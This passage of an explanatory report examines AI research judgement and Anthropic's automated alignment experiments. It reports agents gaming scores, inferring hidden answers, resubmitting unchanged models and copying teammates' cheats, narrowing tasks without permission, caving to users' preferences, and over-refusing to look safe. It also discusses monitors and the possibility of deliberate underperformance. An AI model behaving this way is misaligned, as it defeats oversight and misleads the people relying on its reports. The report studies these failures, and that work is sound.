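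Consistency is also easy to achieve without good judgement. A model that answered 50% to every question would never break the rule above, so failing the test is more informative than passing it.

On TASTE, Fable 5 was about as accurate when it scored proposals one at a time (58%) as when it compared them (60%), but these figures don't show how often its scores agreed with its choices. The two methods could have disagreed on as few as 2% of the pairs, if their errors overlapped as much as possible, or as many as 82%, if they were never wrong on the same pair.

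### What averaging can and cannot fix

A majority vote can remove random errors but not shared ones. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them are right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

With 101 judges, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are. Adding up the probabilities gives

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

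where k runs from 51 to 101 and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. Copies that all make the same errors would stay at 60%.

Suppose copies of a model share a misconception that makes them all give the same wrong answer on 30% of questions. On the other 70%, each copy is right about 86% of the time, independently of the rest. A single copy then scores about 60% overall. The majority of 101 copies scores about 70%, and adding more copies won't raise that further. The copies all agree on the answers the misconception gets wrong, so anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability will trust those answers most.

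Using different models helps only with errors that those models don't share. For numerical estimates, one can divide a typical error into a part S that all models share, a part O that belongs to one model and recurs each time, and random variation N between answers. If these parts are independent and someone asks M models n times each, the average of the answers has an expected squared error of

S² + O²/M + N²/(M × n)

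Suppose all three parts have size 1. One answer from one model then has a typical error of about 1.7. Averaging 100 answers from that model reduces the error to 1.4, and averaging one answer from each of 100 different models reduces it to 1.0. No number of models or answers will bring the error below S.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured these parts of error in 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. The random variation between a model's repeated answers was almost perfectly independent, so averaging removed it. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less. If these errors had been independent, averaging the 15 models would have made this part of the error almost four times smaller, but in three of four sets of questions it hardly shrank. Possible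 mistakes in the answer key, which affected about 5% of the questions, explained only a little of this.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Larger models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, and that the tendency was stronger among more accurate models. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this agreement, since when a key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

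*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this can reduce accuracy in practice. The best of 15 models answered 90.5% of its legal questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The vote also did worse because weaker models could outvote the best one. If the errors had been independent, though, a majority of 15 reasonably good models would have been right on nearly every question.

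Peer review is a closer comparison to research taste than legal questions or numerical estimates, which have right answers that research taste often lacks. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. The AI reviewers also repeated themselves, and one stock phrase appeared in GPT-5.1's reviews of 13% of the papers.

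Baumann and colleagues also looked at 8,015 papers that had received both human and AI-generated reviews. They compared pairs in which the conference had accepted one paper and rejected the other. The accepted paper had the higher average human score in 82% of these pairs, and the higher average AI score in 71%. Some of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself. Most of the conference's reviews were human, so the human averages would usually have combined more opinions, and the people who made the final decisions had read those reviews.

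*Review Arcade* (2026) found that AI reviewers agreed with human reviewers about as well as human reviewers agreed with one another, so the low correlation with human scores is not damning either. The 0.49 figure is more worrying, because an editor who saw two AI reviewers agree might take this as independent confirmation when it partly reflects what the models have in common.

The best evidence on choosing research directions comes from Trehan and Chopra. In 24 of their 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the direction the authors had not recommended, and in three pairs all eight did. If the models had disagreed with the authors independently and at the same overall rate, at least four would have disagreed on about 11 pairs, and all eight would almost certainly not have disagreed on any. OpenAI's two models both consistently disagreed with the authors on 26%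 of the pairs, compared with an average of 16% for any two models. Choosing models from different companies should therefore make their errors somewhat less similar.

Asking a ninth model would not show whether these shared preferences are a bias or good ideas the authors missed, because that model would probably have learned from much of the same text.

### Giving way to somebody's opinion

Researchers who ask an AI system for advice often have a favourite already. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether knowing the user's favourite changes a model's answer, using 106 models and 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat or choosing between job offers. The models could answer only yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's own preference cancelled out. When the user said they had already settled on the option they were asking about,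 agreement that it was the better choice rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

Newer models resist some kinds of pressure to agree but not others. Compared with a neutral question, Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?" but 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?". GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often when the user had already settled on an option. Since "right?" reveals the user's preference as clearly as the other phrasings, Parikh concludes that the models are responding to the form of the request. Developers may have trained them against one familiar way of asking for agreement.

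In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two AI reviewers score real conference submissions, then showed them a reply that answered their criticisms confidently but gave no new evidence. Scores rose for 81% of the papers and fell for none, with an average increase of 0.53 points. A reply can legitimately change a reviewer's mind by pointing out something they overlooked, but these replies offered only confidence. If the reviewers had judged the replies on their merits, some scores should have fallen.

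The same reviewers favoured papers from prestigious institutions and marked down cautious writing. An adviser with these habits would encourage researchers to overstate their findings.

Style alone can also change an AI reviewer's score. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without changing the science, which raised scores by 0.45 points on average. *Review Arcade* found that superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. If one AI agent wrote research proposals and another selected them, the first could learn to improve its scores this way without improving its ideas.

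There seems to be no published test of whether a model changes its choice between two research proposals when it learns which one the project leader prefers. Such a test would be easy to run on TASTE or on Trehan and Chopra's pairs. A model that switched to agree with the leader would be least useful when the leader was about to choose the wrong project. Until someone runs the test, researchers can avoid much of the risk by asking for the model's view before they reveal their own.

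### Keeping to the same standard over a long project

A good researcher changes plans when the results justify it, so an agent can go wrong by sticking to its plans too firmly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents, on tasks from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in a solution. A language model labelled the steps in the agents' records, such as stating a hypothesis, testing it or changing a belief.

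In 68% of the records, an agent gathered evidence but did not use it. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of records, and it revised one because a result contradicted it in only 26%. These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because some runs may have produced nothing that called for a change of mind. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in tasks that mainly required following a known procedure. They also ignored it in 60% of the records for the tasks most like research, which required them to form and test hypotheses. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, which are now old, so newer models may do better.

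Ríos-García and colleagues also measured how often agents solved the same problem on every one of several attempts. In two of the hardest areas, this rate fell below 5% after four to six attempts, so there were hardly any problems in those areas that the agents could solve every time. The rate falls with more attempts only when agents solve a problem on some attempts and fail it on others. Somebody who delegated such a problem and got a good result would have little reason to expect another one from the next run.

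More recent agents instead accept too little evidence. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open scientific problems, with detailed instructions, no time limit and up to five attempts. None of the 105 submissions fully met the scientists' requirements. In a sample of 64 submissions, the researchers found that agents took limited checks as proof that they had met broader requirements, or accepted results despite evidence against them. Some ran fewer experiments than they had been assigned, or substituted an easier comparison, without permission.

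Narrowing a project can be sensible when the original plan turns out to be impractical. But if the agent does this alone and reports success, the user may not realise that it answered a smaller question. The findings don't show that the agents' standards fell over time, since they may have been equally lenient at the start.

Agents can also change course because they have lost information. A long project can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software replaces the early part of the record with a summary. In the case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents could no longer use some of their instructions effectively after this happened. For example, an agent might drop a requirement to repeat every experiment because the summary left it out.

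*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) lists "research goal drift" among the ways automated research can fail, but doesn't measure it. It also warns of agents that keep returning to the same group of papers and select evidence that supports what they already believe. As a remedy, it proposes making the agent keep a record of the original question and the evidence for and against each hypothesis.

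*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tried a similar remedy. An ordinary planning agent proposed hypotheses, tested them and gathered evidence, then moved on to further hypotheses or tests without stating what it now believed. A second agent had to give each hypothesis a probability and tie every change in that probability to a particular piece of evidence. This agent did update its beliefs explicitly, so a person could follow how it reached its conclusions. But a clear record doesn't guarantee that the changes were the right size, or even that the stated probabilities guided the agent's decisions.

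To measure drift directly, researchers could insert the same ambiguous result early in some runs and late in others, then compare how much more evidence the agent required. This would take many long runs, because each would provide only a few comparisons.

### Moving to another field

Few studies have tested whether good judgement carries over from one field to another. The clearest result comes from Mule and colleagues' model, which was specially trained to judge competing methods and was much less accurate outside the fields it had trained on.

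The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied structured their reasoning in much the same way across fields, even when the problems called for different approaches. For example, identifying an unknown substance calls for repeated guesses and tests, while planning how to synthesise a molecule calls for a search through many possible routes. The more capable models had more knowledge and carried out procedures more accurately, but they were no better at adapting their approach to the problem.

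## What happened when AI agents carried out alignment research?

In 2026 Anthropic twice gave teams of AI agents an alignment problem and a score to improve, and both times the agents' best methods beat those of human researchers. The results show agents can do useful alignment research when every attempt gets a quick score. But people had chosen the problems and designed the scores, and the agents could try many more ideas than the researchers could, so the results are weaker evidence of research taste than the winning margins suggest.

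### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them on tasks where human judgement is often wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They train a stronger model on the weak model's labels and check whether the stronger model outperforms the weak one. It can do so because it already has many abilities from earlier training, and even unreliable labels can indicate which of them the task needs.

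In the April 2026 experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the teacher and student were small open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

(S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the student could reach 80% with correct answers. A student that gets 65% after learning from the teacher has recovered 5 of the 20 points, or 0.25.

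Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours over five days and recovered 97%. In the invented example, the student's accuracy would be 64.6% with the researchers' method and 79.4% with the agents'. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

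If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, their total was 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, so part of the 97% may come from picking answers that happened to suit the test data.

### What people decided and what the agents decided

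People chose the problem, the models, the data and the scoring method. They tried to remove patterns that would let a model guess the answers without learning from its teacher. They also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as examining the models' internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. The agents came up with specific methods, designed and ran the experiments, interpreted the results and decided what to try next. They shared their findings on a forum and could reuse one another's code.

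*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, reports that the starting directions helped a lot. Agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 70% of the gap, though this was still almost three times as much as the human researchers recovered. Only one team worked under each condition, so some of the difference between the two conditions could be chance.

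The agents did worse with more detailed guidance. In development runs, they made less progress when they had to follow a fixed sequence from idea to plan to code. Without that sequence, they often tested an idea's main assumption with a quick, small experiment before committing to full training, much as Perez advises human researchers. They also did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. The agents seem to have been better at responding to results than at predicting them.

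The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method that recovered 75% of the gap kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the student's existing representations of them. For instance, it was more likely to keep an example if the most similar examples had the same label. The researchers could understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

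### Why the methods did not transfer cleanly

The agents had developed their methods on the chat task, so Wen and colleagues tried two of the best on mathematics and coding. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but left the student worse than its teacher in coding. It relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

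A trial at production scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which chat replies were more helpful, but the method improved the result by only half a point, which could easily be noise. The method treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence and combines them with the student's initial preferences, but on Anthropic's production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers measured the preferences in only one simple way and suspect that a better measurement would help.

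Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up it scored 78% on the original task, well below the record of 97%. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how the agents' best work would do at production scale. It does show how a method can depend on a feature of the models and data an agent used to develop it. A researcher with good taste would want to know early whether a method had this weakness, but the agents' score gave them no reason to find out.

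### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In the August 2026 follow-up, Chen and colleagues had agents train small open models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, including deception, sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks and revealing private information. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey prepared by other agents. For each method, an agent wrote a short paper explaining the idea before seeing any results, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It could not use a more capable model to write the training examples.

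Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, then combined these figures with a geometric mean. If a method closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score would be

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.34

An ordinary average would give 0.47. The scoring rule gives zero to any method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easiest one.

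The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, they closed an average of 85% over several runs, while six human researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. This compares the best methods from a long search with typical human proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller lead.

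The human researchers were at a further disadvantage. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal, but they never saw its results and couldn't revise it. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the one with the highest score, which luck had probably helped. On three of the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. An agent that scored zero could find out what had gone wrong and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the work between people and agents, and say it is not a direct comparison.

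The agents mostly refined methods from the literature. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a published technique. For deception, the best human and agent proposals shared the same central idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. This taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

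### Did the remedies work outside the benchmarks?

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The chosen methods also improved behaviour on almost all of the researchers' tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and grades the replies.

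But the highest-scoring methods did not always do best when tested in conversation. For two of the failures, Anthropic ran Petri on methods from different parts of the rankings. Petri scores range from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (10th percentile) | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
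| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top made little or no difference. For deception, the top-ranked method closed about four fifths of the gap on the benchmarks but moved the Petri score only a little over a quarter of the way from 7.5 to 1. With only four methods per failure, Anthropic can't tell whether the later gains had no effect outside the benchmarks or an effect too small for the test to detect.

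The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Anthropic had agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, they closed 71% of the gap on it, but their method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. Humans decided to use several benchmarks at once, and without that decision the agents' high score would have meant very little.

Training also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, while scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics mostly held steady or rose. The researchers rejected a method only if a drop in general ability was too large to be chance, so a loss of ten points could pass. Any one of the drops in instruction following could be chance, but if training had no effect and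 the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Anthropic said in its short announcement that the agents had not degraded the models' capabilities, while the later version of the paper says they "largely" preserved them.

In two further runs, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in each of two larger models. On one model, a method scored 48.0, but Anthropic rejected it because the model had started to refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Refusing more is an easy way for a model to look safe, so people had added a check for it before the agents started.

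Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, but Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on a Petri audit of the same ten failures. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

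### Cheating, alone and in teams

Agents gamed the score in both projects. In April, some found patterns in the data that let them skip the teacher. On the mathematics task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. Others selected lucky training runs or worked out hidden answers from changes in their score. The researchers disqualified the cheats they detected, but they had not predicted any of them, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Researchers can't learn how people could supervise a more capable system from a student that copies the most common answer, so an agent that understood the project's purpose should have avoided this even if the rules allowed it.

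In August, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents wrote programs for problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete properly. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, but 94% cheated when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheating program had been accepted.

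Catching the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from using it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheating programs, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected program in the record cheated. They could still learn from it how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

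Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one agent in the network was instructed to cheat. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the network moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may be less resistant, since Vaid mentions another study in which Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were short programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the rates could differ a lot in a real research project.

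The experiments are still relevant to Anthropic's projects, because the agents there shared results and code. Keeping agents apart would stop cheats from spreading, but it might also slow the work. In one August trial on sycophancy, agents closed 23% of the gap with a shared forum and 17% without it, although Anthropic ran each version only once. Starting new sessions may be a less disruptive precaution. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 39% of new agents that took over with the previous agent's notes and 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

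### Good choices or many cheap attempts?

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. An invented example shows how. Suppose one in five of a researcher's proposals works, but only one in fifty of an agent's. The researcher submits four proposals, about the average for each failure in the August study, and the agent tries 150. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

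1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59% for the researcher

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95% for the agent

The agent usually wins, even though each of its ideas is less likely to work than the researcher's. But this requires a reliable score to identify the successful attempt. If somebody had to pick a proposal at random without one, it would work 20% of the time if it came from the researcher and 2% if it came from the agent.

The real agents did better than blind trial and error. They tested assumptions using few resources, and on jailbreaks and overconfidence they switched training methods when another began to do better. In April's development work, Wen and colleagues found that an automatic search picking ideas by score alone could abandon a good direction after one bad result. An agent could read the training records, see that a setting had caused the failure, and try again. These choices take some research taste of the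 kind TasteVal measures.

There is less evidence that the agents chose good directions before they had results. In April, people had to spread them across different directions, and in August they mostly followed the dominant method in the literature. *Athanor* (2026) reports a similar problem in a project where agents trained a model from start to finish for about $12,000. Once the agents could handle the practical work, the clearest limit was the diversity of their ideas.

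Human direction didn't improve the results in August, though. Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams a human researcher's idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own. Both groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas made their early attempts more varied, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. One explanation is that a good starting idea matters little when an agent has a thorough literature survey and can make 150 attempts, but would matter more if each attempt took a month.

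The agents could also devise more original methods when they had to, but these were not reliably better. In runs on sycophancy and power seeking, Anthropic allowed only methods that an AI judge found surprising. The winning methods got higher novelty ratings than the human proposals and did at least as well on the benchmarks as the agents' usual methods. In Petri's conversations, the new method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

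To separate the effect of taste from that of the number of attempts, researchers could compare the human proposals with each agent's first proposal, made before it had seen any scores. They could also give weaker and stronger models the same number of attempts. If the weaker models did almost as well, the results would be due mostly to the search and the score rather than to taste.

Agents do not always beat experts, even on research tasks that can be scored. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that involved finding the parts of a model's internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. The best agents made real discoveries but scored well below the expert baseline. They came close to it at telling a concept apart from similar ones, but did much worse at using what they had found to change what the model wrote.

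### When agents have to choose the measure

AI companies still leave the biggest research decisions to people. In September 2026, OpenAI said that people set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, although it hopes automated researchers will also work on alignment.

An experiment at Meta suggests that human direction is more useful when the agents have to decide what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to create benchmarks for AI research agents and revise each one over ten rounds. With no human direction, it produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the test could hardly distinguish one strong model from another. With detailed instructions and sources chosen by a person, it made a harder benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. Opus 5 scored 66 on that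 benchmark, compared with 83 on one the agent made from a one-sentence instruction on the same topic.

A low score can also mean that a benchmark is broken, so AI judges checked each version for errors and impossible tasks. They found that one version's supporting files revealed the answers. The experiment was small, only one run had no human direction, and some of the improvement may have come from the chosen sources. Still, it helps explain why human ideas made no difference in Anthropic's August study. Before those agents started, people had decided which failures to study, chosen several benchmarks for each, and worked out some of the ways a model could appear safer without being safer.

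## Which alignment work could be delegated now, and with what checks?

On current evidence, people could let AI agents reproduce published alignment results. Agents could also search for methods that raise a safety score, if people choose how to measure safety. People should still choose research agendas and judge whether a system is safe, although AI systems can help by suggesting options and finding flaws. Whether to delegate a task depends on how easily someone can find a mistake and how much harm an undetected mistake would do.

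### Which decisions laboratories keep for people

Anthropic says people still have an advantage in picking important problems, deciding whether to believe a result and recognising dead ends, which covers most of research taste. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

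OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to reporting the findings. High-level planning made up very little of the text. This probably understates the agents' influence, because a decision takes fewer words than a program and agents make many small decisions while they write code. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Without that help, agents would presumably succeed less often.

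Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describe a similar division of work for the early stages of automated alignment research. People set the targets, judge how far results apply outside the experiments, and combine the evidence into an overall assessment. At a later stage, agents would invent new measures and research directions, and people would act more like a funder evaluating the results of a grant.

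### Sorting tasks by checkability and harm

Africa expects AI to automate a research task sooner if people can specify it well, check the output easily and get feedback quickly, and if the task has plenty of training data and draws on few fields. In March 2026 Africa predicted that AI would take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected it to take over strategic judgement last, including setting agendas and weighing the evidence that a model is trustworthy.

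These properties help predict what AI systems will be able to do, but a decision to delegate also has to take account of harm. The expected loss from delegating a task is roughly

P(mistake) × P(nobody finds it in time) × harm

No single level of accuracy is good enough for every task, because tasks differ in how many mistakes people catch and how much time the missed ones waste. As an invented example, suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake 20% of the time, whatever the task. When it reproduces a result, people find 90% of the mistakes, and each one they miss wastes 40 hours, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 40, or 0.8 hours. When it chooses a year's agenda for ten researchers, people find only half of the mistakes in time, and each one they miss wastes 20,000 hours, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 20,000, or 2,000 hours.

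| Task | How people find a mistake | Harm if they miss it | Taste it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a result | Rerunning part of the work | Usually limited | Interpreting differences, knowing when to stop | Agent, with spot checks |
| Improving a measured safety score | Running new tests | Large if a release depends on the score | Designing experiments, interpreting results | Agent chooses methods, people choose measures |
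| Choosing a year's research agenda | Waiting months or years | A year's work, and neglected risks | Choosing problems, knowing when to drop them | People, with AI advice |
| Judging a safety argument | Expert scrutiny, or a failure after release | Possibly catastrophic | Interpreting and combining results, knowing when evidence is enough | People, with AI critics |

### Reproducing a result

AI systems are already good at the simplest kind of reproduction, where a model receives a paper's code and data and reruns everything to confirm the results. Anthropic reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this task, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

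Reproducing a result still takes some taste. Suppose a paper reports that 30% of a model's answers became harmful after training on insecure code, and repeated runs usually differ by about four points. An agent that gets 27% has reproduced the finding. If it gets 12%, it has to work out whether it made a mistake, used a different version of the model, or found a real problem with the paper. It also has to decide how long to investigate before reporting a failure.

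A person should decide in advance how close a match has to be, then check some of the work. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped parts of a reproduction without saying so, and spot checks can find such gaps with little effort. If 4 of an agent's 20 reported results are unsupported, rerunning 5 at random will expose at least one of them about 72% of the time, and rerunning 10 will do so about 96% of the time. The person should pick the sample after the agent reports, so that the agent can't take extra care over only those results.

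### Improving a measured safety score

On small tasks that can be scored quickly, the best models now design experiments at least as well as experts, so agents could choose methods and interpret results without asking for approval. People would decide which failures to work on, how to measure them, and whether to use the best-scoring method in a real system.

That last decision needs evidence beyond the score, because a method can raise the score and harm other abilities. Chen and colleagues checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and they acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure. For example, a model trained not to give in to users might become worse at admitting its real mistakes. Before using a method, people should test it on tasks the agents have never seen, including ordinary requests.

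People should also limit how often they use a hidden test. If they pick the best of 50 methods by its score on that test, they are partly selecting for luck, just as the agents did on the visible one. Testing the winner again on fresh data would give a fairer estimate of how well it works. People also have to revise the benchmarks as models improve, since a test that every method passes can't show which is best.

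### Choosing a year's research agenda

The evidence for good AI judgement is weakest in choosing problems. In Hall and Myers's contest, even recent models' questions mostly lost to a leading scholar's, and most models scored close to chance on TASTE, the benchmark of safety proposals. A team that follows a bad agenda may never find out, because it doesn't see what the alternative would have achieved.

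Agents may also choose the same projects. If 20 agents each picked one of 20 equally good projects at random, about 7 projects would get no attention. If the agents had the same taste, they could all pick the same one. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, argues that safety research will go faster if agents avoid this duplication, and reports earlier work in which a short set of instructions helped them do so. Fantl has since written a letter explaining the procedure to autonomous agents, and tested about 50 versions on about 5,300 agents searching for research directions to find one that they would open and follow. Spreading agents across projects reduces waste but doesn't show which projects are worth doing.

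A human research lead should therefore choose the agenda. The lead could first rank the possible projects, then ask an AI system to look for earlier work, estimate costs and argue against the top choice. To gather evidence about a model's taste, a team could let the model spend a tenth of the computing budget on projects it chooses. This would limit the loss, and after a year the team could compare the results with those of projects chosen by people.

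### Judging whether a safety argument is sound

A safety argument, or safety case, explains why the evidence shows that a system is safe enough to use. Someone judging it has to decide what each result shows, how much the results depend on the same assumptions, and whether there is enough evidence to stop looking.

Human experts find this difficult too. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems such as its sample size and question framing.

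By November the disagreement had narrowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement.

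An AI system could still help as a critic. A person can check its objection that a survey had too few respondents by looking at the survey, but checking its verdict that a whole argument is sound takes about as much work as judging the argument from scratch. People can therefore use an AI critic's objections without relying on its approval.

Researchers disagree about how much judgement a safety argument needs. Africa reports that Carlsmith thinks independent lines of evidence could make safety cases reasonably easy to verify. If so, AI agents could do much of the work by gathering technical results that people can check one at a time. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the lines of evidence would be independent. They point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams used in safety engineering to show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. An AI system could draft such a diagram and people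 could look for missing links, but they would find only the links they could think of.

People also have to allow for a model deliberately doing worse on safety work, although *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of this in four frontier models.

### What each check can catch

Recording an agent's forecasts before an experiment exposes overconfidence and prevents the agent from revising its predictions to fit the result. Each forecast can be scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. An agent that always forecasts 80% averages 0.16 if 80% of the experiments succeed, but 0.34 if only half do. A good score doesn't show that the experiments were worth running, because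 an agent can score well by choosing experiments with obvious results. A person should therefore set what counts as success and ask what each result would change.

Small pilot studies can show that a plan won't work before much computing time is spent on it. Suppose half of a team's proposed projects are workable, and 90% of the workable ones pass a pilot, along with 30% of the others. Then 75% of the projects that pass will be workable. But passing a pilot is weak evidence that a project will matter in two years, and a good idea that works only at a larger scale can fail.

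Judges from different model families can catch errors peculiar to one model. Since models from different companies share many errors, their agreement is not strong evidence that a proposal is good. Disagreement is more useful because it shows which cases a person should read.

A blind comparison can show whether an AI system chooses research projects as well as the people it would replace. A research lead and a model could each pick five projects from the same list of 30. Colleagues who didn't know who had picked which could then carry out all the chosen projects and rate the results. Blinding stops these colleagues from marking down a project because a machine chose it, although they may guess the source if each choice comes with a written explanation. The comparison can't detect mistakes that the colleagues share with the model.

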